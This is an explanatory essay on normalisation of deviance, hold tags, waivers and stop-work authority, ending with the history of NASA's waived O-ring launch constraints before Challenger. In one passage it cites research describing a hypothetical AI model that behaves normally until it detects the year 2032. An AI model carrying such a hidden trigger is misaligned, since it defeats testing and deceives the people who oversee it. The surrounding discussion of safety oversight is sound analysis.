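# Normalisation of deviance and the erosion of stop-work authority

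## Holds, overrides and the meaning of normalised deviance

Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because no harm has followed it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and writers on aviation, medicine and shipping have since used it. The concept applies directly to the formal stops that safety-critical organisations build into their work.

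A hold is a formal instruction that work, a part or a system may not proceed until someone has met a stated condition. An inspector can place a hold on a single bolt, and a regulator can place one on an entire drilling operation. An AI company can place one on the training, testing, internal use or release of a model, which is usually called a pause. The decision to end a hold is called its release. Anyone who proceeds while a hold or a warning is in force overrides it, with or without permission. Many workplaces also give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job they believe is unsafe. Holds, warnings and stop-work authority can all remain in the written rules long after people have stopped following them in practice.

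### The life of a hold tag

The simplest hold is a tag, a physical or electronic label on a part, a machine or a batch. Suppose a technician at NASA's Ames Research Center notices that a bolt hole in a metal bracket for a flight instrument is too close to the edge. The steps that follow come from NASA's *Control of Nonconforming Products and Services* (2023), a mandatory directive for the centre.

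Anyone can start the process on suspicion alone. The technician has to separate the bracket from good stock, label it, tell the project manager or line manager, and open a nonconformance report, which describes how the item departs from its requirements and names the supplier. Under a 1997 procedure at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, the employee instead notified a manager, who attached a "Hold" tag. At Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, NASA's *MSFC Material Review System* (2020), an instruction due to expire in June 2025, provided for a locked store for suspect parts. Safety staff logged each item in and out, and anything too large for the store got a conspicuous "Withhold Tag".

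The Ames project manager then grades the fault low, medium or high by its worst effect in any of five areas: cost, schedule, mission success, equipment and human safety. A cost overrun of more than 15 per cent or a possible injury with permanent or disabling effects makes the grade high. Anything above low goes to a control board with members from the project, engineering and the safety office. A high grade also requires approval from the centre's deputy director.

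The condition for release depends on what the board decides to do with the bracket. Rework brings a part back to its drawing. Repair, as Marshall's instruction defines it, makes the part acceptable although it still does not completely conform. "Use-as-is" means that engineers have evaluated the part and found it completely usable without rework or repair. At Ames, repair and use-as-is both need approval from engineering and from a safety representative. For a repair, the engineers must also define new acceptance criteria, since the old drawing can no longer serve as the test. Safety staff take part in the inspection that releases a reworked or repaired part. The report stays open until staff have completed every agreed action, including re-inspection, and the records must identify who authorised acceptance.

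Organisations also specify who may not release a part or remove a tag. GD-OTS, an American munitions maker, bars its suppliers from passing their own faulty material as "use as is" or "repair" in its terms, *Q613 Nonconforming and Noncompliant Material* (2018). The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls Industries (2022) forbids contractors to remove its red danger tags without proper authorisation, and adds that anyone who does not know what authorisation the removal requires does not have it. This is a sensible default, because a worker who is unsure whether a tag still applies must leave it in place.

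### Fixed, waived or ignored

The bracket can leave the shelf in three ways. In the first, the shop fixes it or makes a new one, an inspector measures the result, and the safety office releases it.

The second is a waiver, a formal override by someone with the authority to grant it. A stress engineer calculates that the bracket will carry its load despite the misplaced hole, and the board approves it for use as it is. At Ames such a decision must rest on an analysis of the root cause, the effect on design margins, the remaining risk and the consequences for safety. The analysis also covers cost and schedule, so the board can consider the deadline openly. The directive also lets a manager release a product for urgent use before the checks are complete, provided that its records show the checks as incomplete, that nobody builds it into an assembly where the remaining checks become impossible,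 and that the release goes through the waiver process.

In the third case, work continues despite the hold. The assembly team needs a bracket on Friday, but the board does not meet until Tuesday. Someone pulls the tag off, bolts the bracket in with the tag still attached, or closes the report with the words "OK to proceed".

Only the fix and the waiver leave a documented resolution, meaning a record of what was wrong, what people did about it, and why the hold may end. Neither can be done properly without that record, because an inspector needs criteria to judge a repair, and a board needs a description of the defect it is weighing. People can go ahead without describing the problem, and even a signed "OK to proceed" records the permission without the reason for it.

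A waived bracket and an ignored bracket may have the same misplaced hole, and both may perform well. But when a second bracket arrives with a similar fault, an engineer can read the waiver's load calculation and check whether it covers the new case, whereas after a silent override she can learn, at most, that the last bracket flew and nothing happened. Ames also has a manager who looks for patterns across all nonconformance reports and sends the quality and safety offices a quarterly assessment, which cannot include a fault that was never properly recorded.

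American nuclear law does not allow the third ending. *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations and in force in various versions since 1970, requires staff to review a nonconforming part and then accept, reject, repair or rework it under documented procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule, *Nonconforming materials, parts, or components*, has the same four outcomes. For a significant fault, the 1970 criteria also require the plant to find the cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report both to management in writing.

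### Who can stop, and who can restart

A tag covers one item, while other stops cover a machine, a job or a whole site. These other stops differ most in who can trigger them and who can end them.

| Kind of stop | Trigger | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Hold tag on a part, machine or batch | Anyone who suspects a fault, or a manager whom that person tells | A review board or safety staff, after a recorded decision |
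| Stop-work order on a job or site | A manager, inspector or regulator | Normally the authority that issued it |
| Interlock on a machine or process | A sensor or switch, automatically | The return of the safe condition, or a person able to bypass the device |
| Stop-work authority over a task | Any worker | A designated person in charge |

A cessation order in surface mining is a clear example of a stop-work order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imminent dangers and harms*, a federal representative ends the order by written notice after determining that the conditions behind the danger are gone. The mine operator cannot make that determination. Regulators can also stop work for reasons unrelated to immediate danger. The Code's *When may the Regional Supervisor direct an SOO or SOP?* permits a suspension of offshore operations or production when a company has failed to comply with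 a law, an order or a term of its lease.

Some holds are planned in advance and apply whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The nuclear criteria, for example, provide for mandatory inspection "hold points", beyond which work may not proceed until a designated representative consents.

An interlock triggers without human judgement. For instance, a switch on a machine guard cuts the motor when the guard opens. Engineers call this a hard stop because the user cannot override it from the controls, and they call a warning that the user can dismiss a soft stop. An interlock is a hard stop only while nobody bypasses it, and maintenance crews sometimes have to bypass it. The American offshore rules allow for this by requiring operators to keep descriptions of their interlock systems and to have written procedures for "bypassing and flagging out-of-service equipment".

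Those same rules, the *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, contain an unusually complete legal definition of stop-work authority. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the federal offshore safety regulator, administers them. The two relevant sections, 30 CFR 250.1930 and 250.1931, date from 2013. An operator must make everyone on the job, contractors included, both responsible for halting work that poses an imminent danger and free to do so, or to refuse a task, without fear of reprisal. A danger counts as imminent if people could reasonably expect it to kill or seriously injure someone, or to do significant damage to the environment. This is narrower than a right to stop any job that seems unsafe. A worker who notices a slow deterioration that might cause harm next year would have to report it another way.

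Anyone who receives a notification to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job must ensure that the work halts in an orderly way. Only the person with "ultimate work authority", who makes final decisions about activities and operations on the facility, may decide that work can resume, on the grounds that the danger has passed or never existed. The operator must make sure that everyone knows who holds this authority at all times, and when several facilities are working together, one person must hold it over all of them.

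A deckhand can stop a drilling operation, but only the person with ultimate work authority, who may not be the deckhand's supervisor, can restart it. The weak point is the written record, because someone must record the decision to resume only "as soon as practicable", so work can restart first. The two sections also do not list what the record must contain. An operator could apparently satisfy them by writing down only the time and a name, which would not be a documented resolution.

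The nuclear criteria require quality staff to report to a level of management high enough to give them sufficient independence from cost and schedule where these conflict with safety. The offshore sections also set no such condition for the holder of ultimate work authority, who has the final word on both the facility's operations and its safety. This does not make the decisions bad, but the person with the power to restart work can also be under pressure to keep to the schedule.

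### What Vaughan's term covers

Vaughan's original case was damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) recounts how this damage came to seem acceptable as one flight after another returned safely. The definition that people usually quote is on the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Normalization of Deviance* page, attributed to Vaughan (1996). In it, the members of an organisation become "so much accustomed to a deviation that they don't consider it as deviant", although they are far outside their own safety rules.

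A passage from her book, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, has a different emphasis. It describes how engineers and managers together developed a definition of their situation that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" while evidence to the contrary kept arriving. On this account, the important change is in a group's shared judgement of what counts as a problem, and the broken rule is only part of it. *The Normalization of Deviance*, an essay on an Emory University blog, likewise applies the term both to the failure to follow rules and to the process by which that failure becomes normal at work. Counting violations is therefore not enough to identify normalised deviance. An auditor learns more than she could from the count if she asks why a running machine has a hold tag on it and hears that it has always had one.

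Deliberate misconduct differs from normalised deviance. Vaughan objected that the focus on managers and rule violations after the accident had drawn attention away from the shared process by which deviance became normal. A worker who forges an inspector's signature knows the standard, breaks it and hides the fact, whereas people whose deviation has become normal have no reason to hide it. Knowledge of the rule does not reliably separate the two. Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance* gives several reasons why hospital staff depart from rules. Some do not know that the rule exists, or learned the deviation from a colleague without realising that it was one. Others know the rule and break it because they think that following it harms the patient. Concealment is probably a better sign of misconduct than intent. Misconduct can also lead to normalised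 deviance. The first technician to pull a tag for a Friday deadline may know that he is breaking the rule, while the apprentice watching him takes it for the procedure.

Normalised deviance differs from a single error in that people have come to accept it. A technician who misreads a tag number and fits the wrong bracket will agree that he made a mistake once a colleague points it out. If the same thing happens every month and the crew has stopped remarking on it, it has become normalised deviance.

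A justified exception is harder to separate from normalised deviance, because it is also an accepted departure from the standard. A waiver should mean that someone with authority has examined the particular departure and given a reason other than past luck for allowing it. It should also have limits; Marshall's instruction authorised nonstandard repairs "on a one-time basis only". But a tenth waiver for the same misplaced hole might be justified mainly by the fact that nothing has yet gone wrong with the nine earlier brackets. It could have every required signature and still normalise the deviance, though the written record would give a later reader a chance to notice.

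Experience can show that a standard was too strict. Ten sound brackets might help justify moving the permitted position of the hole, if engineers also know what loads the brackets carried and how close they came to failing. The organisation can then change the standard openly, so the next bracket will conform and need no tag. The Oak Ridge procedure required the manager and the quality specialist, after accepting a deviation, to make sure that the drawings were revised to match, where applicable.

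## Theories of why repeated overrides weaken a stop

A crew that has fitted nine misdrilled brackets without trouble will find it hard to take the tag on the tenth seriously. Sociologists, engineers and management scholars differ on how competent people reach that point, but most of their explanations do not assume carelessness or dishonesty. The main theories are limited because they grew out of the study of accidents, and organisations that relaxed a rule without coming to harm, or that noticed and tightened it again, are rarely investigated.

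### How an exception becomes a precedent

Vaughan went into the Challenger records expecting to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's winter 2025–26 retrospective, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she instead found documents in the National Archives showing an agency that consistently followed a clear decision procedure. She then had to explain how people could follow the procedure and still accept a growing danger.

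Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for wildland firefighters, calls the first exception the critical decision. Engineers who expected no damage to a part found some, analysed it and accepted it, then used that acceptance as a basis for judging the next case. Each later decision seemed correct and unremarkable on its own, and the people making these decisions noticed only in hindsight that they all led in the same direction.

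The same thing could happen to the bracket. Suppose the drawing requires 10 millimetres between the hole and the edge, and the review board accepts a bracket with 9 after a proper load calculation. Some months later a bracket arrives with 8.5, and the board compares it with the 9 it passed before. After a few more steps the shop is working to a limit of 7 millimetres, although nobody decided that 7 was safe.

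The order in which warnings arrive also affects how people read them. Vaughan calls a signal "mixed" when good news follows a warning. If a month of sound brackets follows a tagged one, for instance, the crew come to believe they have fixed the fault. A "weak" signal comes from circumstances that nobody expects to see again, such as a batch drilled during a power cut. "Routine" signals are so frequent that people take them as confirmation that they understand the process. These are probably the most damaging to a hold, because their frequency reassures people when it should worry them.

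*Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes a process called fine-tuning. Engineers and managers pursue partly inconsistent goals while both try to learn from experience. Repeated success changes their beliefs about the chance of future success, and they adjust the work accordingly. A plant that holds every batch until an inspector has tested ten bolts might test five after a clean year, and two after another. Each cut seems justified by the data, but fine-tuning lowers the real chance of success, and Starbuck and Milliken hold that it continues until a serious failure occurs.

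This is too strong as a general law. In a 2006 chapter for a NASA history volume, Vaughan notes that the agency always halted flights to correct faults that clearly threatened to bring down the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but did not halt them for a thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. So some holds kept their force while others lost it, even though the organisation and schedule were the same. This evidence suggests that holds are most likely to weaken when the danger is hard to demonstrate.

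### Schedule, effort and correct procedure

Vaughan gives three connected causes: production pressure, a culture in which the deviation looks like correct procedure, and structural secrecy. Production pressure acts long before anyone argues over a particular hold. NASA's leaders had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which required frequent launches. By the time the schedule reached the engineers, it was a normal part of the job, and nobody had to tell them that it mattered.

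The culture combined this concern for the schedule with two demands that sound like safeguards. Engineers had to support every launch recommendation with quantitative data, and everyone had to follow the rules on paperwork and hierarchy. The demand for data made it harder to stop a launch. As long as the existing data showed that the hardware was safe to fly, engineers could not interrupt the schedule for tests to find out why it was behaving as it did, and a hunch did not count as evidence. People who had completed every step the rules required believed they had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan concludes that the managers and engineers were conforming to the demands of their workplace, and that "deviance" is the wrong word for what they did.

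A culture like this reverses the burden of proof. Doubt was enough to justify hanging the tag, but to keep it there the inspector has to show that the bracket is dangerous.

Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, offered a more mechanical account, which does not depend on anyone changing their beliefs. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may happen. Managers push work away from economic failure and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards this third boundary. People also vary how they do a job from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and this gives them many chances to discover what saves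 time or money. The work is therefore likely to migrate steadily towards the limit of acceptable performance without anyone planning it.

An override fits this picture because it immediately saves the worker effort and the manager a delay, while the benefit of obeying the hold is an accident that does not happen. Rasmussen also doubts the usual remedies. He argues that safety campaigns counter these pressures only while they continue, and that wider margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them, citing radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. By the same reasoning, if a plant adds a second hold because crews ignore the first, they may soon ignore both.

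### Why the drift stays out of sight

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's name for the way an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody is hiding anything. Senior managers at NASA depended on project groups for engineering information, and the groups reported that the problem was acceptable after explaining away the warning signs. The formal reviews before each flight then ratified that conclusion. According to Vaughan's chapter for NASA, the internal safety staff relied for money and authority on the organisation they were checking, and an external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Some people at the edges of the discussion had relevant information but did not feel entitled to speak because of their rank, location or speciality. Written stop-work authority might not have helped them, since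 they doubted their standing to use it.

Rasmussen adds an engineering reason. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so defeating one has no immediate, visible effect. Suppose a bracket can cause an accident only if an inspection, a load test and a backup bolt all fail, and each fails independently one time in a hundred. The chance of all three failing is one in a million. A crew that skips the inspection raises it a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, but no crew will fit enough brackets to notice. If another department has also dropped the load test without telling the crew, the chance is one in a hundred. Each group could truthfully report that its own shortcut had never caused trouble. Rasmussen therefore expects layered defences to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

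Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, developed a related theory from a military accident. In 1994, according to ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift*, two American F-15 fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 peacekeepers. Snook attributed the accident to "practical drift", which his publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure. He found that the people involved had behaved much as one would expect.

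Practical drift is most dangerous where groups meet. An assembly team may get into the habit of removing tags while it reworks parts, which is harmless as long as the team knows which parts it is working on. But a test team that still follows the written rule will take a missing tag to mean that the part has been released. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, treated the same shootdown as a lack of adequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. An investigator taking that approach would ask which manager should have noticed that the two teams were reading the tag differently, and what information she would have needed to notice it.

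None of these theories is about hold tags in particular. Applied to tags, they give an auditor different things to look for.

| Theory | What changes over time | Likely sign in the handling of holds |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | The group's judgement of what counts as a problem | Complete paperwork that cites earlier acceptances as grounds for the next |
| Fine-tuning | The margin that people think they need | Release conditions that loosen after each run of successes |
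| Migration to the boundary | Daily practice, under pressure from cost and effort | Overrides that rise with deadlines and staff shortages, and return when a safety campaign ends |
| Practical drift | The local habits of each unit | Two units that give different meanings for the same tag |

### What a run of harmless overrides can show

People who override a hold often defend the decision by saying that they have done so many times without incident. The strength of this defence depends on the number of overrides and can be worked out with a short calculation.

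Suppose each override has the same unknown probability *p* of causing harm, and the outcome of one does not affect another. The chance that *n* overrides in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. At any higher rate, a record of that length with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

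After 6 harmless overrides, the upper bound on the failure rate is 39 per cent. It falls to 12 per cent after 24, or roughly one failure in eight or nine attempts, and to 3 per cent after 100. It takes 299 to get below 1 per cent. The true rate could be close to zero, since the bound is not an estimate. But after six harmless overrides, a crew cannot rule out a failure rate of one in three, and few people would knowingly accept those odds when a failure could cause serious injury.

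Harmless overrides are still some evidence that overriding is safe. Suppose a supervisor thinks it equally likely that overrides cause harm once in a thousand times or once in twenty. Six harmless overrides should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 57 per cent, and a total of 24 should raise it to 77 per cent. If she feels certain after a month without harm, she is much more confident than her evidence justifies.

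The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, and this is often the weaker assumption. An engineer who has seen ten brackets hold on a light instrument has learned little about whether an eleventh will hold on a heavy one. Challenger's final launch followed 24 shuttle launches without a failure, but the temperature forecast for it was lower than for any of them. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, describes an equivalent problem in *Low probability estimation* (2025). He explains that a catastrophic failure can be too rare for random testing to find, then become much more likely when an AI system is used in conditions unlike those of the tests. One of his examples is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, which no number of random tests on today's inputs would reveal.

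Repairs make a clean record even harder to interpret. NASA's engineers examined the O-rings after each flight and made changes to prevent further damage. According to Columbia Magazine, these fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. It would probably have kept returning for a while even if the fixes had done nothing, since most flights with a rare fault end safely. The engineers would have learned more by measuring how close each part came to failing than by noting only that it had held.

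### When an override is the sensible choice

Many holds stop work that is safe, and a worker who overrides one of these saves time without causing harm. Whether overriding is reasonable in general depends on how often holds are right and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 jobs are hazardous. The hold catches 90 per cent of the hazardous jobs, so it stops 18 and misses 2. It also stops 20 per cent of the 980 safe jobs, which is 196. Only 18 of the 214 holds (8.4 per cent) are on hazardous jobs, so a worker who complains that the holds are nearly always false alarms is correct.

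She may still be right to act on them. Let *C* be the cost of stopping and *L* the loss if she overrides a real hazard. The expected loss from an override is 0.084 × *L*, so stopping is the better choice whenever *L* is more than about 12 times *C*. If a stop takes an hour, the crew should accept it to avoid anything worse than about twelve hours' loss, and almost any injury is worse than that. If the worst outcome is a scratched panel that takes an hour to repaint, they should carry on. These figures assume that every real hazard does harm when ignored. If only one in five does, *L* has to exceed about 59 times *C*.

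She may still learn the wrong policy from her own experience. If she overrides every hold, she has a 59 per cent chance of getting through the first six without meeting a real hazard, and a 12 per cent chance of getting through 24. In a large workforce, many people's own experience will suggest that the hold is useless, even where obeying it is clearly worth the money.

A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of erosion. Two crews could each override 193 of the 214 holds, or about 90 per cent. One crew examines every job, overrides 193 false alarms, and stops for all 18 real hazards and 3 safe jobs. The other overrides without looking and can expect to pass about 16 of the 18 hazards. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell these crews apart. She would need to know what each crew did before proceeding, which a documented resolution records.

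The person who decides may also not face the same consequences as the organisation as a whole. A technician who stops the line gets the blame for the delay that afternoon, while the loss from an accident would fall mostly on other people, perhaps years later. Overriding the stop can therefore serve his interests better even when *L* is a thousand times *C*. This is one way the pressures Rasmussen describes could weaken a hold even when everyone involved understands the arithmetic.

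Reducing false alarms also helps. If the hold stops 5 per cent of safe jobs instead of 20, there are 67 holds instead of 214, and 27 per cent of them are real. Stopping is then worthwhile once the loss exceeds about four times the cost of stopping. A quick check before release can help even more. If a five-minute inspection cleared 95 per cent of the false alarms among the original 214 holds and never cleared a real hazard, about 28 jobs would remain on hold. Eighteen of them would be hazardous, so the crew would have good reason to take the holds seriously.

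### The backlog

An override leaves open what was wrong and whether it mattered. If people override holds faster than others can answer those questions, the unanswered cases accumulate.

Suppose a site makes ten overrides a month and its engineers resolve and document six. The backlog grows by four a month and reaches 48 after a year, which is 40 per cent of the year's overrides. If the engineers take the oldest case first, they will not reach an override made at the end of the year for another eight months. By then the part may be inside a finished assembly, and the technician who fitted it may have left. Raising the pace to ten resolutions a month would only stop the backlog from growing. To clear the 48 within another year, the engineers would have to complete fourteen a month, more than twice their original rate.

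With the hold from the earlier example and a crew that overrides it without looking, about four of the 48 open cases would be real hazards, and nobody would know which four. The cases could also combine, since Rasmussen points out that whether one person's action is safe can depend on which defences others have already breached. Forty-eight open cases on the same system make 1,128 possible pairs, and a reviewer who takes the cases one at a time will not examine any pair.

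A long list also changes how people treat the items on it. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA's list of critical items contained so many problems that people took each one less seriously, as Vaughan reports in her chapter for NASA. An engineer with 48 cases on her desk has a strong incentive to close some of them with "OK to proceed". The count would fall and her manager would see progress, although nobody had resolved the problems in those cases. A site that tracks its backlog therefore needs to read a sample of the closed cases as well as count the open ones.

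### The case for departing from the rule

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how people keep complex work going under changing conditions. Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker, two of its best-known writers, argue that departures from written rules often keep work safe, and the school rejects the idea that they are mainly a threat. On this view, no procedure can cover every situation, so people have to adjust, and their adjustments are a large part of why things usually go well. Someone who counts only the adjustments that preceded accidents will greatly overestimate how dangerous adjustments are.

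Much of the support for this argument comes from Rasmussen, even though his theory of migration is a theory of drift. He observes that people in practice never follow rules and instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike simply by working according to the rules. People who write an instruction usually have one task in mind, but the worker has several under way at once. Studies of nuclear power operators repeatedly found them modifying their instructions, and their violations appeared quite rational given the workload and the time available. He adds that after an accident it will always be easy to find somebody who broke a formal rule by following established practice. Dekker is also associated with both positions. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* lists his 2011 book *Drift into Failure* beside the works of Rasmussen and Snook as a foundation of drift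 theory.

Vaughan's findings also count against strict obedience to rules as a remedy. On the night before the Challenger launch, the participants applied their usual rules on evidence and rank to a situation that those rules did not fit. Vaughan compares them to firefighters who struggle to drop their tools in a crisis. She says that perhaps the hardest problem the case raises is how to train people to follow safety rules automatically under pressure while still recognising a situation that the rules do not cover.

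The resilience argument is strong against general procedures but weaker against a hold placed on a particular item. People who write procedures can't foresee every circumstance in which they will be used, but an inspector who tags a bracket is looking at that bracket. A worker who disagrees can ask her about it or apply for a waiver. Automatic interlocks and computer warnings are more like procedures, because their designers set the conditions in advance for cases they never saw. They can go off for no good reason, and in an emergency an interlock may block the action that would make the plant safe. An override of an automatic stop therefore deserves more benefit of the doubt than an override of a tag an inspector has just placed.

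Rasmussen proposes making the boundaries of safe operation visible and giving people the chance to learn to cope with them. He thinks work close to a known boundary may be safer than work with a wide margin, because a wide margin is likely to shrink unpredictably under pressure. A tag that reads "hole 8 mm from edge, minimum 10, may crack under vibration" fits this advice better than one that reads "HOLD", because the crew can see from it what they would be risking.

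An investigator can test whether a habit of overriding is adaptation or erosion by re-examining a random sample of overridden items. With the hold described above, indiscriminate overriding would leave a real hazard in 8.4 per cent of them. A sample of 50 would then contain about four hazards on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 1 per cent. A clean sample would therefore be good evidence that the crew can tell false alarms from real ones. It would be much more informative than 50 harmless outcomes, because the investigator also counts hazards that happened to do no damage.

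If crews override stops because they are adapting to the work, their overrides should vary with features of the job, such as the type of part or the load it will carry. Overrides that cluster before deadlines point to production pressure instead. But deadlines can coincide with unusual jobs, so the investigator should compare similar jobs at busy and quiet times.

She can also ask people for their reasons. Vaughan recommends an anonymous questionnaire on how often workers break rules and why. A worker who is adapting should be able to say what the hold protects against and what they did instead, for example that they measured the hole and moved the bracket to a lighter instrument. A worker who can say only that everyone does it has probably lost track of the hazard.

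A favourable result does not stay valid indefinitely. A crew may have sound reasons for ignoring a temperature warning in a mild climate and keep ignoring it after the company moves the equipment somewhere colder. The original reasons no longer apply there, so the investigator would have to take a new sample.

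## Challenger and Columbia: waived launch constraints at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in its right booster rocket. Six months earlier, a NASA manager had placed a formal hold on launches because of damage to a closely related joint, and he had waived it for every flight since. The Rogers Commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, investigated the accident. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reproduces enough memos, tracking entries and testimony to trace the hold from beginning to end.

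### A backup seal that might not work

Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, shipped them in segments that crews joined at the launch site. Each of the resulting "field joints" had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a secondary one behind it, with putty to shield them from the burning fuel. Another joint, also with two O-rings, attached the nozzle. The joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint.

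NASA graded parts by the worst result of a failure. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, and 1R if it also had a backup. In November 1980 NASA graded the field joint 1R, although a 1977 test had shown that the joint's metal parts bent away from each other at ignition, which could leave the secondary O-ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, had reported in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Marshall's managers accepted his view of the secondary O-ring only after more tests in 1982, and they changed the grade to 1 on 17 December.

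The new grade meant the joint broke a 1977 rule that shuttle systems had to be able to suffer a failure and still complete the mission. The programme needed a waiver to keep flying. Officials processed it outside the formal control board, although representatives of the board signed it. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before STS-6 flew. Two other NASA officials told the Rogers Commission that he approved it so that STS-6 could fly, but Weeks denied any connection.

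The people who approved the waiver did not really believe that the joint lacked a dependable backup seal. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme manager, testified that he had expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. Weeks recalled the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Most problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall still listed the field joint as 1R, and the Rogers Commission found the old grade in Marshall's tracking system five weeks after the accident. A manager who relied on those reports would have believed that the joint had a dependable backup.

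### The constraint of July 1985

NASA called this kind of hold a launch constraint. Bob Lindstrom, a manager at Marshall, had set out the rule in a memo of 15 September 1980. Every open problem graded 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a constraint until engineers had found a way to prevent it from recurring and decided when the fix would take effect. The only exception was if there was sufficient reason, such as a different configuration, to conclude that the problem "will not occur" on the vehicle about to fly.

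On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary O-ring, only about 0.28 inches thick, had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inches. Erosion of the primary was more than twice the maximum of 0.070 inches that engineers had predicted at a February review, and erosion of the secondary was eight times the predicted maximum of 0.004 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, dated 10 July in the tracking record, that applied to flight 51-F and every later flight.

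Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that a launch constraint meant "we have to address the observations" at the review before each flight. When Rogers asked if that meant thinking about them, Mulloy said it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within past experience and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it were still valid. Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor under Mulloy, also described a constraint as something the review had to address. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, understood it more strictly, to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control.

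Lindstrom's rule required either a fix or a good reason to expect that the problem would not recur, but Mulloy applied the constraint as if it required only a presentation. A joint could burn on flight after flight and still pass if the damage stayed within limits that engineers had already seen or tested.

### The case for each waiver

Mulloy had reasons for letting the shuttle fly. Before a launch, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks. The engineers concluded that on 51-B, where the pressure had been 100 pounds per square inch (psi), the putty had held back the air and hidden a bad primary seal. A check at 200 psi would blow through the putty and expose the leak. The higher pressure was a change of configuration, so it could arguably have satisfied Lindstrom's rule for the first flight. Mulloy also had reason to expect the secondary ring to seal if the primary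 failed. A mathematical model predicted that the secondary would lose at most 0.075 inches, and in tests a ring had sealed after losing 0.125 inches.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the model did not closely fit the data behind it and that its predictions could easily be too low by a factor of two. Doubling 0.075 gives 0.150, which is more erosion than the tests had covered. Mulloy answered that a purpose-built test rig had given results close to the model's, but he had not known about the scatter in the original data.

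The higher test pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the O-rings. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, told Mulloy that the nozzle joint had had problems on one in eight flights with a 50 psi check, five in eight at 100 psi and seven in eight at 200 psi. Mulloy objected that the type of putty, its layout and the reuse of booster cases had also changed, so nobody could blame the pressure alone. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison, although the Rogers Commission judged the pressure a likely cause of the erosion. It is a weaker defence of the waivers, because the new check could find a faulty ring but did nothing to keep hot gas away from a good one.

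Inspectors found the following damage on the six flights that Mulloy allowed to proceed before Challenger, according to the Rogers Commission.

| Flight | Launch | Nozzle joints | Field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Heat reached a primary O-ring | No damage |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in two places on one ring | No damage |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | No damage | No damage |
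| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion | Gas passed the primary O-ring in two joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion in both boosters, and gas passed one primary O-ring | No damage |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion in one booster, and gas passed the primary O-ring in the other | Erosion in one joint |

Five of the six flights had heat damage or escaping gas in a nozzle joint, and on the last two, gas again got past a primary O-ring. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that the problem must not recur.

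These waivers were recorded in the tracking report, which gave reasons for accepting the risk. Mulloy testified that project staff had initialled the report for each flight. It still did not document a resolution, because the reasons explained why the joint would probably survive more damage, while the cause of the damage remained. Mulloy testified that he had also waived the constraint for Challenger's final flight, 51-L, but there was no written waiver for it.

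Mulloy also had sole authority to impose and lift the launch constraint. "Okay, you put it on and you take it off," Rogers said to him, and Mulloy agreed. Wear brought him the reasons for each waiver, but Wear worked on the same project. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked how many constraints they had been waiving from flight to flight, Wear could not tell her.

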